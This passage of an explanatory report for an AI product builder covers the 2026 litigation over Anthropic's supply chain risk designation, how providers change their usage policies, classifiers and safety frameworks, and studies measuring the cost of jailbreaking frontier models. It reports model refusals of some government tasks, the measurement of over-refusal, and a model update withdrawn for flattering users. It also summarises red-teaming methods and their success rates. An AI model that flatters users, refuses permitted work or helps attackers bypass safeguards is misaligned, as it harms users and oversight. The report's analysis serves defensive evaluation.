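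The 2010 law's definition of the risk refers to an adversary, but the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation in such a list must also be malicious, and Hegseth had made no finding of malice. The majority rejected this and, according to passages of the opinion that Anthropic later quoted, read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", a reading under which a supplier's motives do not matter.

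A company that trains a model controls how it behaves, so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer that criticises the ruling, lists the other facts the majority relied on: Anthropic could in theory supply updates, Claude had refused some government tasks in the past, and Anthropic had expressed concerns about the department's "AI-first" strategy.

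The department had not given Anthropic the advance notice that the Act requires. The majority called the omission harmless because Anthropic later responded and its answers changed nothing. It also cited urgency, since the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The majority accepted that Anthropic's statements were protected speech but found "no causal connection" between them and the designation. In its view, the department acted because contract talks had failed.

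Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented. The Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. This must be an error for "did not", because the majority upheld the designation on the ground that Anthropic met that definition.

The courts can both be right about the definitions, because they interpreted different laws. An analysis on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, also says that the D.C. Circuit distinguished the California reasoning without rejecting it. But the courts contradict each other on the department's motive. The dates can't show which court is right, because Anthropic refused the contract and criticised the department in the same public statement, one day before the announcement. Lin's strongest evidence is that the department kept negotiating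 with a company it had just called an unacceptable threat. In support of the majority, the department had not reacted this way to Anthropic's public advocacy before the talks broke down.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about how far the majority's reading could go, suggesting that a cloud company might count as a supply chain risk for threatening to cut off a government customer that hasn't paid its bills. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court took key meanings from a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats. Mondaq's analysis concludes that, under this reading, ordinary training, safety guardrails and use restrictions can all count as manipulation if they risk disrupting a government function. This raises a question about OpenAI, which says it can update the classifiers on a live military service.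 That is more control than Anthropic had over a model it had already delivered. The department accepted OpenAI's arrangement, so technical control alone doesn't seem to have driven the designation.

### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. In the petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor, and that it ignored the notice rules and the evidence of retaliation. Outside parties had filed fifteen briefs in the case by then, including one supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

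On 18 November, the government asked the full court to refuse Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Requests for a rehearing by the full court rarely succeed. But two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided at that point.

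In the meantime, Lin's injunction blocks the designation under the 2010 law, but the designation under the 2018 Act stands, so the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. That restriction is narrower than Hegseth's original order. According to Mondaq's analysis, a contractor has to act only when a contracting officer directs it to in writing, and the prohibition covers work done "as part of the performance of the contract". A contractor may still be able to use Claude elsewhere in its business, but it should be ready to document that this use is separate from its work on the contract.

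### The clause for civilian agencies

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. After Trump's order of 27 February, the GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies.

In March 2026 the GSA drafted a contract clause for civilian agencies that barred a model from refusing a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies, meaning rules the vendor chose rather than rules the law imposes. Such a clause would address refusals like those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It would also have covered much more than wartime uses, since providers choose most of the rules in their usage policies.

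Vendors would have had trouble complying. When a trained model declines a request, nothing in its answer shows whether the reason is a law or a company preference, so a vendor would have had to identify the discretionary refusals and remove them. A builder selling a product to an agency would have been in a worse position than the provider. It would have been promising that the model would not refuse, which only the provider could ensure, and it would still have been bound by the provider's usage policy, which could forbid what the agency wanted.

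In its June draft, the GSA removed the bar on refusals based on a vendor's own policies, which ended the direct conflict between an agency's contract and a provider's rules. Both texts were drafts, though, and a vendor's obligations to an agency come from its signed contract. A builder that sells to a federal agency should check each solicitation and contract amendment for the bar, because an agency could ask for it again.

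### What an ordinary builder can infer

The homework company uses the commercial model under the commercial usage policy, not Claude Gov or a classified cloud, and none of the disputed uses involves its pupils. Anthropic allowed the military to conduct offensive cyber operations under a separate policy while its commercial rules stayed stricter. Like other exemptions, a concession to the military affects the homework company only if the provider changes what all its customers use.

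Anthropic's commercial policy doesn't seem to have loosened under this pressure, since the October revision tightened its rules on weapons and surveillance. Its revised safety framework is a separate matter because Anthropic changed those commitments by its own decision. OpenAI's and Google's military terms reveal little about their commercial safeguards. OpenAI's statement that it would not supply models with the "guardrails off" describes one contract, and Google's reported promise to adjust filters covers the government's requests. A builder that asks either company about other customers' exemptions should also ask about government contracts.

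Anthropic's refusal is some evidence of how the company behaves under heavy pressure, but it concerned two uses that Anthropic had publicly called red lines. It can't show how hard the company would defend a filter on sexual content or self-harm if a large commercial customer found it inconvenient.

A builder can learn more from the dispute about availability. Within days of Trump's post, agencies across the government had cut off Claude, including ones with no military role, such as the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. When a provider defends its safeguards, a builder may therefore lose access to the model, at least for some customers,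 without having had a say in the decision.

The Anthropic order could affect the homework company even if it never works on weapons. If the company sold its assistant to the schools that the department runs for the children of military families, a contracting officer could apply the order to that contract. The company would then have to use another provider's model for those pupils and test that model's refusals on self-harm and drugs from scratch. It might keep Claude for its other schools, but it would need records showing which model answered which pupils.

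The department's worry about control also applies to the homework company, and in one respect more strongly, because the provider of a commercial service can change its classifiers while the product is running, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Claude Gov stayed the same after delivery, and the department could test each replacement before using it.

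## When the provider changes its own safeguards

A provider can also change its safeguards without any customer asking. It can rewrite a policy, release or retire a version of the model, or adjust a classifier, and the change affects every product built on the model. The homework company may hear about a new policy weeks ahead, but it may never hear about an adjusted classifier.

### How each change reaches a builder

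A new usage policy changes what the builder may do, even if the model behaves as before. Anthropic gave customers 35 days' notice of the revision that took effect in November 2026. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* described it as the first revision in more than a year. A builder shouldn't assume it will always get that much notice unless its contract guarantees it.

Some of the new rules require companies to change their products. The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* reports that when Claude controls equipment that could injure people, a qualified operator must be able to stop it. A company selling robot arms to schools would have had five weeks to add a stop control. The homework company is more likely to be affected by the new ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude, because bored pupils insult chatbots. Hindustan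 Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reports that the ban does not cover ordinary frustration, and that Anthropic will enforce it mainly by letting Claude end the conversation. If the company's version of Claude can do this, the software needs something to show pupils when it happens.

A provider's safety framework affects builders indirectly, through the classifiers the provider adds or the models it holds back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could put in place immediately. It could block answers, send questions on a subject to a less capable model, or make its monitoring more sensitive. As a last resort, it would replace the model with a weaker one. Anthropic promised to choose the safe option that changed customers' experience least and to tell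 its board, but the passage includes no commitment to notify customers.

When a provider retires a model version, requests to it stop working, so the builder has to switch to another version before then. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and OpenAI published a shutdown date with each retirement. Both companies can revise these terms, and a cloud platform may keep its own timetable, so the builder should check the page of the platform it buys from. The notice gives the homework company time to test whether the new version still declines requests for methods of self-harm, but the provider doesn't promise that the new version will. Some model names always point to the newest version, so a builder can also receive a new version without a retirement. To avoid this, the builder should use a name that identifies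 one fixed version.

Classifiers are the safeguard that can change with the least warning. A classifier scores each message and blocks any that score above a threshold. If a pupil's message about self-harm scores 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 blocks it, but raising the threshold to 0.7 lets it through. The provider can change the threshold without changing the model's name or version number.

In plans it published in October 2024, Anthropic described classifiers that it would update regularly as it found new ways around them. Those updates are good for safety, and announcing each one in advance could help attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) comes closest to a promise. It says that protections against chemical and biological weapons will stay at least as strong and that Anthropic will publish updates in its Risk Reports. These come out every three to six months,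 so a customer could learn of a change months after it happened. The promise doesn't cover self-harm classifiers, so the homework company would have to run its own tests repeatedly to detect a change to one.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers only catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed from the first version in September 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

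Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, shows how the pledge worked. Anthropic set thresholds, such as a model being able to significantly help people with a basic science education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply the "AI Safety Level 3" protections. One set of protections had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and another had to stop most attackers from stealing the model's parameters.

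The promise to pause training depended only on the protections against theft. If a model in training became at least as capable as one that needed those protections, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Weak protection against misuse would block a model's release to customers but wouldn't pause its training.

The pledge also had an exception. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

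Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this structure. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following "unilaterally". In place of fixed requirements for future models, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and Risk Reports, in which it argues that the risks of its models are justified.

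The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Neither commitment applies if even one close competitor is careless, although that is when the public might most want somebody to slow down.

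Anthropic's reason for the change is that risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this "has not yet arisen".

In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added two practical reasons. First, its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and even an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Second, the highest levels of security seemed out of reach for a single company. Anthropic could have defined those levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but said it preferred to rewrite the policy openly before its models reached them.

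Critics reply that the rewrite gave up the most important promise. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who says version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered by listing decisions that included delaying the Mythos model, filtering biology requests aggressively and clashing with the Department of War. thezvi accepts that these decisions cost the company a lot.

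Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes acts against its commercial interest, but it doesn't address the complaint that outsiders can no longer point to a rule that requires Anthropic to stop. Every rival can also make Anthropic's argument about rivals, and if each developer waits for the others, none will pause. However, the footnote in version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its requirements, so critics may be overstating how firm the old pledge was.

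Events later in 2026 support both sides. By July, Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its commitments don't cover. In late November it postponed pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wanted time to strengthen security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic therefore slowed down without a rule that forced it to, but it chose the length of the delay and could have chosen not to delay at all. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and the February rewrite moved Anthropic from "required" towards "willing".

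Non-binding goals can still lead to real work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February, to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched everything outside researchers found through its reward programme. Anthropic reported meeting the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, by its own assessment.

The rewrite shows the company that a provider can replace its best-known safety promise without advance notice, although this change doesn't affect what the homework assistant tells a pupil about self-harm or drugs.

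### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe harm in areas such as biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's, although the announcement doesn't say.

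Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision, including a response from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. It also reported criticism of OpenAI for making it voluntary to test whether its models could spread disinformation.

| Document | When a rival's conduct matters | What the company may do | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|---|
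| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | A rival is close behind, and Anthropic lacks strong evidence that all such rivals are careful | Continue without delay | Publish its reasoning in Risk Reports |
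| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | Confirm the change, announce it, check the added risk and stay "more protective" |

OpenAI's provision applies only after a release, which outsiders can see. Anthropic's newer rule depends on its own estimate of how close and how careful its competitors are, which outsiders can hardly check. But OpenAI itself judges whether an adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk, and the rival's safeguards, which it presumably has to exceed, might be very poor.

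The wording above dates from April 2025. OpenAI later published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, about its legal obligations, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". In the newer document, OpenAI says it will "continue to use and evolve" the older one. A builder should therefore check whether the provision is still in the latest edition and save both documents, since they can define catastrophic risk differently.

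### Pressure from users and regulators

The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI concerned dangers that no ordinary customer had complained about. Two other cases show what happens when the public objects to a provider's decision.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and on the same day removed GPT-4o, its earlier default model, from the menu in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmer manner. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and they had it again within a week. He also promised plenty of notice before any future retirement. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

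GPT-4o's warmer manner was partly a safety problem. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it presented GPT-5 as less prone to this. Restoring GPT-4o gave subscribers back a weakness OpenAI had been trying to reduce, so their protection weakened without anyone having to switch off a filter. Developers were much less affected by these changes, because OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API.

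In the other case, the public wanted tighter safeguards. From late December 2025, users of the social network X used Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women, and some of children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. xAI owned X and ran Grok as an account there, so the edited images appeared in public replies.

On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make such images. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on 12 January Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X. Two days later X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. The governments' actions probably forced this stricter rule, though public anger was also growing at the time.

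X's announcement was about the Grok account. Reporters who tried the separate Grok app afterwards could still get sexualised images. A builder using xAI's models in its own product therefore had no reason to assume the fix applied to that product.

Paying users got the safeguard loosened in days, while regulators and public criticism took about two weeks to get one tightened. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but who had influence in them matters to the homework company. Its pupils pay the provider nothing and its schools are small customers, so if a provider loosened a safeguard that children need, a regulator would be more likely than the company to get it restored.

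### Keeping and comparing versions

A builder can't prevent these changes, but it can make sure it notices the written ones. Providers replace documents on the same web page, and help pages often have no version number, so the builder needs to keep its own copies.

1. Save every document that the product relies on, with the date of saving, the version number and the date it took effect. For the homework company this means the usage policy, the guidance on products for minors, the platform's filter documentation, the model retirement page and the safety framework.
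2. Save them again every month, and whenever the provider announces a change.
3. Match the old and new clauses by subject. A text-comparison program will mark changed words, but after a full rewrite it marks nearly everything.
4. For each pair, write down who has to act, whether the verb is "will", "aim to" or "may", what condition applies and by when. List any old clause that has no counterpart, because a reader of the new version alone can't see that it has gone.
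5. Record whether the change affects the product and who decided that.

Providers sometimes do part of this work. Anthropic lists every version of its scaling policy up to May 2026 and provides a marked-up comparison for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists none for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. In the change log for that version, Anthropic only calls the rewrite comprehensive and links to the announcement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report, which a builder can check against its own notes.

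Anthropic's clause on how it changes the policy shows why it helps to compare versions line by line. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to "update the public version of the RSP before any changes take effect". In version 3.0, it promised to "publicly share the updated version prior to or on its effective date". The only difference is that under version 3.0 Anthropic can publish a change on the day it applies. The same people still propose and approve changes, and Anthropic still records the differences in a change log.

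Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 is dated 24 February, the same day the version took effect, when the old sentence was still in force. Whether Anthropic kept to that sentence depends on what time it posted the text. The new wording no longer promises advance notice, and the announcement doesn't mention the change. The homework company would record that the provider promises no advance notice of changes to its safety framework, so the company shouldn't tell schools that it will have any.

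A provider's summary can also make a change sound smaller than it is. Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision", but under it the security standard no longer had to protect against theft by employees with ongoing access to the model's parameters. Anthropic made this change in the same month that it first put the standard into use. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. That may be right, but a customer worried about theft would want to know about the change.

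Rewriting one definition can tighten one part of a rule and loosen another. In version 3.0 the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons applied to a model that could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By version 3.4 the capability requirement was higher, since the model had to be able to stand in for scarce world-class specialists, but the damage only had to be comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic summarised the revision as tracking the threat better. A builder should record the two changes separately, because neither "stricter" nor "looser" describes the whole revision.

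## What it costs an attacker to get past a provider's safeguards

Users can also get past safeguards that the provider has left unchanged. No provider can rule this out, so researchers measure how hard it is.

### Hours, money and the share of requests answered

Some researchers give a specialist access to the model and record how long the specialist takes to find a bypass that works reliably. This method comes closest to what a determined attacker would do, but the result depends on the specialist's skill, and the method takes too much expert work to repeat for many models.

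Others estimate the cost in usage fees. They send thousands of automated attacks through the provider's API, the interface other companies' software uses to call the model, and calculate how much an attacker would pay before finding a reliable bypass.

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of prohibited requests that a model answers when researchers attack it with a fixed set of methods. A model can score well on this measure by refusing almost everything. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on weapons, terrorism and crime, therefore pairs each prohibited request with a harmless counterpart to test whether the model also refuses legitimate questions. The homework company needs both measures, because its pupils also have legitimate questions about opioids.

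A model may refuse 98% of a fixed set of attacks even though an expert who is free to try new ones can find a reliable bypass in a few minutes.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. The non-profit ran the same attacks on four companies' flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI.

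For the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Software assembled 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The attacks used 360 prohibited requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattack.

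Each attack went through three rounds in each domain. It had to succeed on at least half of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. An attack counted as universal only if it passed the last round. The early rounds saved the cost of fully testing attacks that were clearly failing.

They found no universal bypass for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, nor for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert's (77%) were universal in at least one domain. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks and 231 of the expert's (46%) were.

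FAR.AI first calculated a price per universal bypass by dividing what it spent on the random attacks by the number of universal bypasses they produced. The result was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone. A bypass counted towards the $58 figure if it worked in a single domain, and the researchers found no universal bypass in biology for Grok 4.5. The announcement also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain, which doesn't match these results.

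An average of this kind is a poor guide to what one attacker would spend, because a real attacker needs only one bypass. The researchers therefore made a second estimate, which is roughly:

cost ≈ price of one attempt × number of attacks tried before one works × attempts spent on each attack

If an attempt costs 10 cents, one attack in 20 is universal, and the attacker makes an average of 18 attempts with each attack, finding the first universal attack costs about $36. In FAR.AI's estimate, the attacker saves money by first trying each attack on eight requests and running the full test of 103 attempts only if at least half succeed. FAR.AI also raises the estimate when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, since an attacker who misses one of them will probably miss the rest.

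| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyberattack | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

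An attacker who skipped the quick check would pay much more, between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5 and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers varied the other assumptions, the dollar amounts changed, but Grok was always the cheapest, followed by Gemini, and the other two were far more expensive. A builder can therefore trust the ranking more than any single price.

### What "over $14,200" means

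FAR.AI estimated the $14,200 figure statistically rather than observing anyone pay it, and used it wherever it had found no universal bypass. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. An attacker should then expect to try more than 330 before finding one that does. FAR.AI multiplied a minimum number of attempts, calculated this way, by the cost of testing each attack.

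The figure is the same for Grok's biology safeguards as for Claude's cyber safeguards, so it can't show which is stronger. It mainly reflects how much FAR.AI tested. The real cost could be far higher, or there may be no such bypass.

The estimate also counts only usage fees. It assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and it leaves out the attacker's time and the risk that the provider notices the traffic and closes the account. These omissions make the prices too low.

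Other choices make the models look safer than they are. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers because they cost too much to run at this scale. It considers these attacks particularly effective against the best-defended models. The automated scoring also missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers found, and 33% in biology. If it had missed a third of every attack's successes in biology, even a perfect attack would have scored about 67%, below the 75% bar. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because FAR.AI found ten universal biology bypasses in the older Grok 4.3. Still, the biology results probably overstate the models' safety somewhat.

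A test that finds no universal jailbreak is little guarantee that none exists. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol found none, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by one of the researchers behind FAR.AI's results, reports that a universal jailbreak got the model to help with cyberattacks.

### Google DeepMind's objection

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He said Google tests its models extensively against severe misuse and uses several layers of protection.

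FAR.AI accepts much of this. It calls the leaderboard a floor, and it did not check whether the answers it obtained were accurate enough to help anyone do harm, so some of the 249 bypasses it counted for Gemini may have produced useless answers. But Shah's point doesn't explain why the same attacks failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the omissions in FAR.AI's test would mostly cause it to miss weaknesses in Gemini rather than report false ones. A builder can treat a poor result on the leaderboard as strong evidence of a problem, but a good result shows only that the model withstood these attacks.

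The results also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but in November its announcement still listed the four models from July. Other rankings changed a lot in that time. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own index. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked Grok 4.7 third.

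A new version's safeguards can also improve in one domain and get worse in others, so results from one domain can mislead a builder about the rest. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 no longer had the biology weaknesses of Grok 4.3, but was about as easy or easier to bypass in the other four domains.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models in partnership with their developers. Its specialists develop new attacks during testing, whereas FAR.AI uses a fixed set of automated attacks, so the institute's results show what a skilled and persistent person can do.

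The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The Institute had found a universal bypass for every system it tested. The answers it obtained with these bypasses were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so Shah's objection does not mean that a bypass necessarily makes the answers much less accurate.

The report also compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one, but more than seven hours to develop a new bypass for the other, about 40 times the effort. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer. It names neither the models nor their makers, so the difference may come from two companies' priorities as much as from progress over time. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the domains companies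 defend most heavily.

A model's safeguards can be much weaker for some subjects than for others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the Institute, reported that bypassing one model's safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The Institute explains that companies build some classifiers for a single category of request, which leaves other categories with much less protection. It also found models that answered some prohibited requests without any bypass.

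More capable models weren't reliably safer. In a public competition that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, an AI security company, capability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack. The Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the provider puts into them. The homework company therefore can't assume that a newer or cleverer model will protect pupils better. (Open-weight models were much quicker to break than well-defended closed ones.)

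Tests from late 2026 support the same conclusion. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested consumer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that all four refused at first, but each gave investigators a viable attack plan in under 12 hours. The investigators weren't looking for a bypass that works across a whole class of requests, so their times aren't comparable with the Institute's. In December, Gray Swan released a tracker of 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

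### How the test changes the ranking

A builder who compares models by attack success rate also needs to know how long the attackers kept trying. Cisco tested 15 closed models with single messages and with attacks that continued over several messages. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the longer attacks raised the success rate from low single digits to nearly 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's Claude models were strongest against single messages, but between 11% and 16% of the longer attacks on them succeeded.

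The models also ranked differently. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single messages, but longer attacks succeeded against it least often, about 8% of the time. The longer test is more realistic for the homework company, since a pupil can try again after a refusal and a tutoring session may run to dozens of messages.

Builders can also affect how hard a model is to bypass by changing its reasoning setting. Reasoning is the providers' term for a model working through a problem in text before it answers. Cisco found that 88% of the longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded with reasoning off, the default, and roughly half as many succeeded with it on. FAR.AI ran most of its tests at high reasoning levels because models are generally harder to bypass at those levels. If the homework company turned reasoning down to make answers faster and cheaper, its model might be easier to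 bypass than the one in the published results.

### The strongest scores cover the wrong subjects

FAR.AI's leaderboard, the UK Institute's longest times and *Fortress* all concern weapons, terrorism or serious crime. Providers have put the most effort into these subjects, so a good score on nerve agents is weak evidence about the safeguards that pupils need.

FAR.AI argues that if a provider's safeguards are weak in the domains where it has tried hardest, they are probably weak elsewhere too. That seems reasonable, but strong safeguards in those domains don't imply strong safeguards elsewhere. The model whose safeguards took 5 hours to get past for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harms would have looked very secure to anyone who read only the biology result.

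In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) of McGill University tested topics much closer to the homework company's. They ran 420 multi-message attacks on chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They covered six categories of harm from a Canadian online safety bill, including inducing children to harm themselves, and left out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons. In about 35% of the attacks, the chatbot provided the harmful content in full.

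The differences between providers were as large as in FAR.AI's test. Through the API, which is how the homework company would reach a model, the attacks succeeded in 62% of runs on Google's Gemini, 62% on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat and 2% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku (one success in 60 runs). Google's consumer app gave usable information about overdoses in two of six attempts about self-harm by children, and OpenAI's API produced text rationalising severe food restriction in two of six attempts. Claude refused every such attempt.

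OpenAI's results suggest that a provider's name is a poor guide to how well any one of its models is protected. FAR.AI found no universal bypass for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on weapons and cyberattacks, while Steel and colleagues got harmful content from GPT-5.3-chat in most runs. The models and attacks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a company that chose a cheaper OpenAI model because the flagship had done well on the leaderboard would be relying on a test of a different model on different subjects.

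The consumer apps are no better as a guide. Steel and colleagues got harmful content from ChatGPT's app in 38% of runs, much less often than through the API, but the app often served a different model, so they couldn't tell whether its extra protections explained the difference. Only 5% of attacks on Meta's app succeeded, because a classifier blocked the rest before the model could answer. An app's filters don't come with the API, so the homework company would have to supply its own. Language can matter too. Attacks on Gemini's API succeeded in 77% of English runs and 47% of French ones.

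Sometimes an attacker needs no bypass. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to write persuasive messages on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never did on the most extreme subjects. Before estimating how hard the safeguards are to bypass, the company should therefore check whether the model refuses prohibited requests when they are made plainly.

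### When many people share one bypass

A universal bypass that costs $14,000 to find is still a risk to a school product. No pupil will spend that much, but only the first person has to, and everyone else can copy the bypass for almost nothing. If 1,000 people share it, the average cost is $14 each, and that average keeps falling as more people use it, until the provider fixes the weakness.

| People who use it before the fix | Average cost per person |
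|---|---|
| 1 | $14,000 |
| 10 | $1,400 |
| 1,000 | $14 |
| 10,000 | $1.40 |

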